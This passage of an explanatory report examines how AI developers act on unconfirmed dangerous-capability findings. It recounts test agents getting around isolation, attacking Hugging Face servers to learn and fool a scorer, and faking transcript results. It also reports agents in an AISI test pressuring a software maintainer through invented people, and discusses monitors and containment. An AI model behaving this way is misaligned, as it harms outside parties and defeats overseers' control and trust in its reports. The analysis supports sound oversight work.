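Containment can also hinder the investigation. An intruder who loses access stops revealing what they wanted, so some organisations redirect the intruder to a sandbox and watch. NIST warns that delaying containment in this way can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems, and advises incident teams to consult their lawyers first.

An easy precaution is worth taking on weaker evidence than a full escalation. In the worked example, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless escalation, a 1% chance that the case is real justifies escalating. If taking a precaution needlessly is a tenth as bad as escalating needlessly, and the precaution prevents the same harm, it is worth taking at about a 0.1% chance. An AI developer has only a few flagged results per model, so it may be able to take such precautions each time.

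### Acting on doubt about Astra, Opus 4 and Gemini

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and 25 days later it confirmed that the model had them. In the meantime, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and moved testing into isolated environments. Monitors read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests, and could call in security staff to interrupt it. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet the new requirements, so testers could keep studying the model.

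Anthropic had acted on similar doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stricter than any earlier Claude model had needed. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and security controls that make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional.

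OpenAI slowed Astra's development as a precaution until it knew more, whereas Anthropic released Opus 4 while the question was still open and relied on the new safeguards to limit the risk. Anthropic's approach lets people use the model sooner, but any weakness in the safeguards affects the public before the question is settled.

Google keeps some safeguards even when it thinks a model is below the threshold. With Gemini 3 Pro, it kept mitigations for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even though the model had not crossed the alert threshold for those weapons. Google also allows a safety margin for flaws in its tests and its assumptions about attackers. If it cannot rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, it labels the model accordingly and adds mitigations. A mistaken verdict does less harm under this policy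 because some protection remains in place, but outsiders will find it harder to tell what Google would do differently if the verdict changed.

### The case for waiting for proof

Precautions slow research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the August decision could also delay Astra's release.

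The checks also burden users. Astra's monitors may interrupt even long tasks that have nothing to do with security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the company's API stops. Security researchers who had to wait for access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities could not use them to find and fix flaws in the meantime.

A precaution can delay the evidence needed to lift it. After the July break-in, OpenAI blocked the test its agents had been taking and did not automatically allow lower-risk cyber tests to resume. That was a sensible response to a dangerous test, but a developer can't learn whether its model is dangerous while testing is stopped.

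Another argument for requiring proof before acting is that competitors may not wait. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it withdrew its commitment to pause. Axios suggested that OpenAI's August announcement could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. One such case shows that a company can do this alone, but not whether its rivals become safer or move ahead.

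The public may also take developers' warnings less seriously if developers keep withdrawing them. Something similar happened at 3CX, which dismissed genuine alerts partly because antivirus tools so often flag internet phone apps. The evidence that this would happen with developers' warnings is thin, though, and developers issue far fewer warnings than antivirus tools do. Google's doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think lasted three months and ended with a few lines in a report on another model, so many people may never have known about the warning.

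The best-known dispute over an early warning concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first declined to release in full in 2019 because it feared misuse. The company then released larger versions in stages. When OpenAI discussed this episode in a 2025 account of its approach to safety, its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, accused it of rewriting history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the account tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

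Brundage's objection is strong when the evidence arrives only after release. The fact that GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless does not show that the caution was a mistake, just as finding that a spreadsheet is harmless does not show that the analyst should have left the laptop connected. But a developer could use this argument to defend almost any restriction, however long it lasted or however little it achieved.

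The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the measure causes little disruption and is reversible, and the check will be quick, as it was with Astra's cyber skills. Waiting for proof makes more sense when a measure does lasting damage or when nobody can say what would end it. Doubts about biological weapons can last much longer than doubts about hacking, since a laboratory trial takes months and its results may be out of date when it finishes. Security teams can limit this problem by deciding in advance how long a containment measure should last, but OpenAI gave no end date for its August measures.

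### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began as a routine check of what OpenAI's models could do. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days, without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without direct internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

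OpenAI let two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate for six days at its offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

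Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They obtained passwords and other credentials, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of a computing cluster there on 19 July. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Nobody had tampered with Hugging Face's public models, datasets or applications, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

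Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described them as trying to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged that the main aim was information about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%, although METR did not have time to check these judgments closely.

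Many of the agents had already worked out the flags they needed without breaking into anything. They attacked another company because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the flags, and they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

The test itself contributed to this. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks (198 of 898), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks help explain why agents started looking for ways to cheat, but not why so few stopped. METR found that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active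 on the board before the attack joined in.

The findings about scale are more reliable than those about motive. Records of the messages show how many agents took part, but the investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates investigated and could redact the published report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

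### The alert that staff explained

OpenAI had a chance to stop an earlier run. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found its agents using an internal service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The validation had worked in one sense, because the responders confirmed that the activity was real and traced it to the company's own test. They may therefore have treated it much as an analyst treats a benign trigger. But the scanning was not safe just because a test had caused it. Another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know how significant this was.

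That alarm came in early July, after the agents' activity overloaded the internal service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the known route in and rebuilt the service. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and internet access again.

NIST warns that if a team searches only superficially for signs of an intrusion, it can underestimate the intrusion and let it continue elsewhere. Closing a route and removing stolen accounts may shut out an ordinary intruder, at least for a while, but OpenAI launched new agents with the same kind of task, and they found another way through.

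Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's staff found evidence that their own agents were involved only after a new alert on 19 July. NIST advises organisations to take reports from outsiders seriously, including claims that the organisation's own systems are attacking someone else. In this case, nobody could make that claim until the two companies compared their evidence.

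In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It now runs high-risk work in isolated virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, monitors must read its reasoning. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down one kind of test across the company.

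Under the rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the decision of 27 June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting the activity, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection. In July, the agents took about 11 hours to go from reading files on a Hugging Face server to running commands there, so an hour would have been fast enough if the monitors had noticed. OpenAI calculates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring techniques.

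### A check with the safeguards off

An analyst who opens a suspicious file in a sandbox expects it to be hostile, but AI testers often relied on the model to attack only the target they had given it. The July incident shows that such a test can cause harm even in a sandbox, especially in cybersecurity, where the test measures the same skill a model needs to break out. Checking a flagged result is also more dangerous if the result is real.

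Better elicitation makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI had removed safeguards and given agents large computing budgets to see their full ability, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that running the test with the instructions and software from its products could cut attacks on surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Leaving those protections on would make the test safer, but testers would learn less about what someone could do after getting around them. Testers who want to measure full ability need barriers that hold even when the model behaves badly.

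AISI's *Incident Report* describes another test that reached outsiders that month, even though the sandbox held. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

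Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which implies that it misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

Some of AISI's tasks also had faulty instructions that made an agent believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI now plans to check that each task has a legitimate solution, which is probably one of the easier precautions. This check would not be enough alone, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is therefore adding live monitoring and will require a reason for each decision to allow internet access.

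Agents can also damage the evidence a test is meant to produce. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked results, in which the record showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples were small trials that were easy to spot, but METR could not exclude subtler ones. A retrieved flag is strong evidence of hacking skill only if the agent had to break in to get it, but these agents had worked out their flags another way, so a tester who looked only at the score could have credited a model with an exploit it never wrote.

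The break-in was itself evidence of the agents' ability, since they had beaten a real company's defences. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that AI safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, and in September it named Astra as the first model it had rated Critical. The agents found unknown flaws and used them without human direction, which supports the experts' view. OpenAI's lower rating also has some support, because hundreds of agents pooled their work against one main target, while part of OpenAI's definition of Critical requires a model to succeed against many hardened systems.

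OpenAI has since built a safer test for the same behaviour. It gives a model ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulated environment with decoy systems that the model could attack instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The difference is encouraging, though less so if Astra recognised the decoys as part of a test.

### Who learns of an unconfirmed finding

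OpenAI made its doubts about Astra public within a day. A White House official told Axios that the company had also voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. No federal law required OpenAI to report the finding, and the administration was still working out how the government would evaluate models before release.

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A worrying test score is not a critical safety incident, but the largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, by default every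 three months. OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra in 25 days, so a quarterly summary could arrive after such a question had been settled.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office without undue delay. As in California, this duty covers events, not results that merely suggest what a model might do. Developers that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice also give the office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. The office could learn of an unconfirmed finding from this report, but perhaps long after the developer did, and it may never receive a report on a model that stays inside the company.

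GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) examines what the AI Office can learn about biological risks and concludes that the rules leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks. Regulators can see little of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to emerging biological findings, before or after release. They also struggle to compare evaluations, because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than public releases, even though such programmes can change what a model will help with.

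Reporting every doubtful result has drawbacks. Many will turn out to be wrong, a detailed report could help an attacker, and a small regulator might not have the staff to assess the results. Security teams also usually do some analysis before notifying outsiders, but they can notify them before the investigation is complete. AISI briefed the authorities, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it discovered its agents' behaviour, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

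GovAI recommends that developers state in advance what response each capability threshold will trigger, report uplift in a standard format, and set up procedures for escalating biological findings after release. Some of its recommendations depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. If developers stated their responses in advance, the office could check whether they responded to a warning as promised, but it would still need to be told about the warnings they dismissed.
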